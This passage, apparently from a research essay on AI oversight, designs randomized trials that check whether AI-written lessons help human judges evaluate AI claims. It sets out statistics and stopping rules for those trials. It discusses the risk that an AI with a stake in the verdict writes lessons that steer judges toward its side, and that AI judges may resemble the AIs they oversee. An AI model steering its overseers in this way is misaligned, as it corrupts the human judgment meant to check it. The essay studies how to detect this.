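The opposite error is also possible. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (2026) warns that simulated learners can make teaching look more effective than it would be with real ones. *StudentSim* (2026) reviews evidence that simulated students differ from real ones in how often they solve problems and in the mistakes they make. This matters for a lesson on confounding, which has to correct the mistakes real people make. *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* (2026) proposes specifying exactly what a simulated learner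 knows, but concedes that developers may be unable to enforce the specification.

Even the direction of an effect can differ between human and AI judges. Debate improved people's accuracy in the experiment by Carro and colleagues but had mixed results with weaker AI judges. An AI judge may also resemble the AI it oversees more than a person does. Kenton and colleagues list this as a limitation of their training experiments, in which the judge and the AI it oversaw had similar designs and training data.

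AI judges are still useful for discarding bad lessons before people see them. They can also reduce the number of human verdicts needed. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) proposes having an AI rate every item and people rate only some, then combining the two sets of ratings statistically. In the simplest version of such a design, where AI ratings cost nothing and have a correlation of r with human ones, the number of human ratings needed is multiplied by 1 − r². A correlation of 0.5 would reduce the number of judges needed from 353 to about 265. The result still depends on the human ratings, so the AI can't replace people.

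### Test questions that are too easy to teach

The designers can only score questions whose answers they know, and somebody usually understands those questions well enough to explain them. Confounding, for example, has textbooks, familiar examples and experts who can check the lesson, while an AI's newest idea may have none of these. The trial could therefore give an accurate estimate of how well the protocol works on the questions where designers need it least.

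The designers could look for this problem by running the trial with concepts of varying difficulty, such as ones that need one, three and six new ideas. If the lesson adds 11 points, then 6, then 1, they have no reason to expect it to help with a concept that needs twelve. They could also use recent results that experts have settled but nobody has yet turned into teaching material.

They should also limit what they claim. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* provides a template for claims that includes the people, the task, the comparison, the effect and its interval. The first set of invented results would support the claim that, among adults who did not understand confounding, a neutral lesson raised accuracy in debates about tables of results by 11 points (4 to 18) compared with unrelated reading. Extending the claim to research proposals or new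 mathematics would require another trial.

### Results that should stop the protocol

The designers should write down the stopping rules before collecting any verdicts. They should not treat an inconclusive result as a pass, because almost any protocol would then pass a trial with too few judges.

1. Stop if judges do worse after a wrong-side lesson than with no lesson. In real use nobody knows which side is wrong, so such a protocol can turn a judge who might have been right into one who is confidently wrong.
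2. Stop unless the whole 95% interval for the steering gap lies below a limit, such as 10 points. If the true gap is zero and accuracy is about 70%, some 330 judges per arm give an 80% chance of meeting this rule. If the true gap is 5 points, it takes about 1,300.
3. Stop if the neutral lesson doesn't improve accuracy on questions the AI gets wrong. Gains elsewhere may only mean that judges have learned to agree with the AI.
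4. Don't use the protocol for harder concepts than those in the trial if the benefit shrinks, or the steering gap grows, as the concepts get harder.

The first set of invented results clearly fails the steering rule, even though its neutral lesson worked. The designers might keep that lesson if a human expert wrote it and no partisan could alter it. They shouldn't let an AI with a possible stake in the verdict write the next lesson.

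Designers who revise a protocol and test it again need new questions and new judges, and should report every attempt. A protocol whose true steering gap is exactly at the limit has about a 2.5% chance of passing one trial by luck, but a 22% chance of passing at least one of ten.
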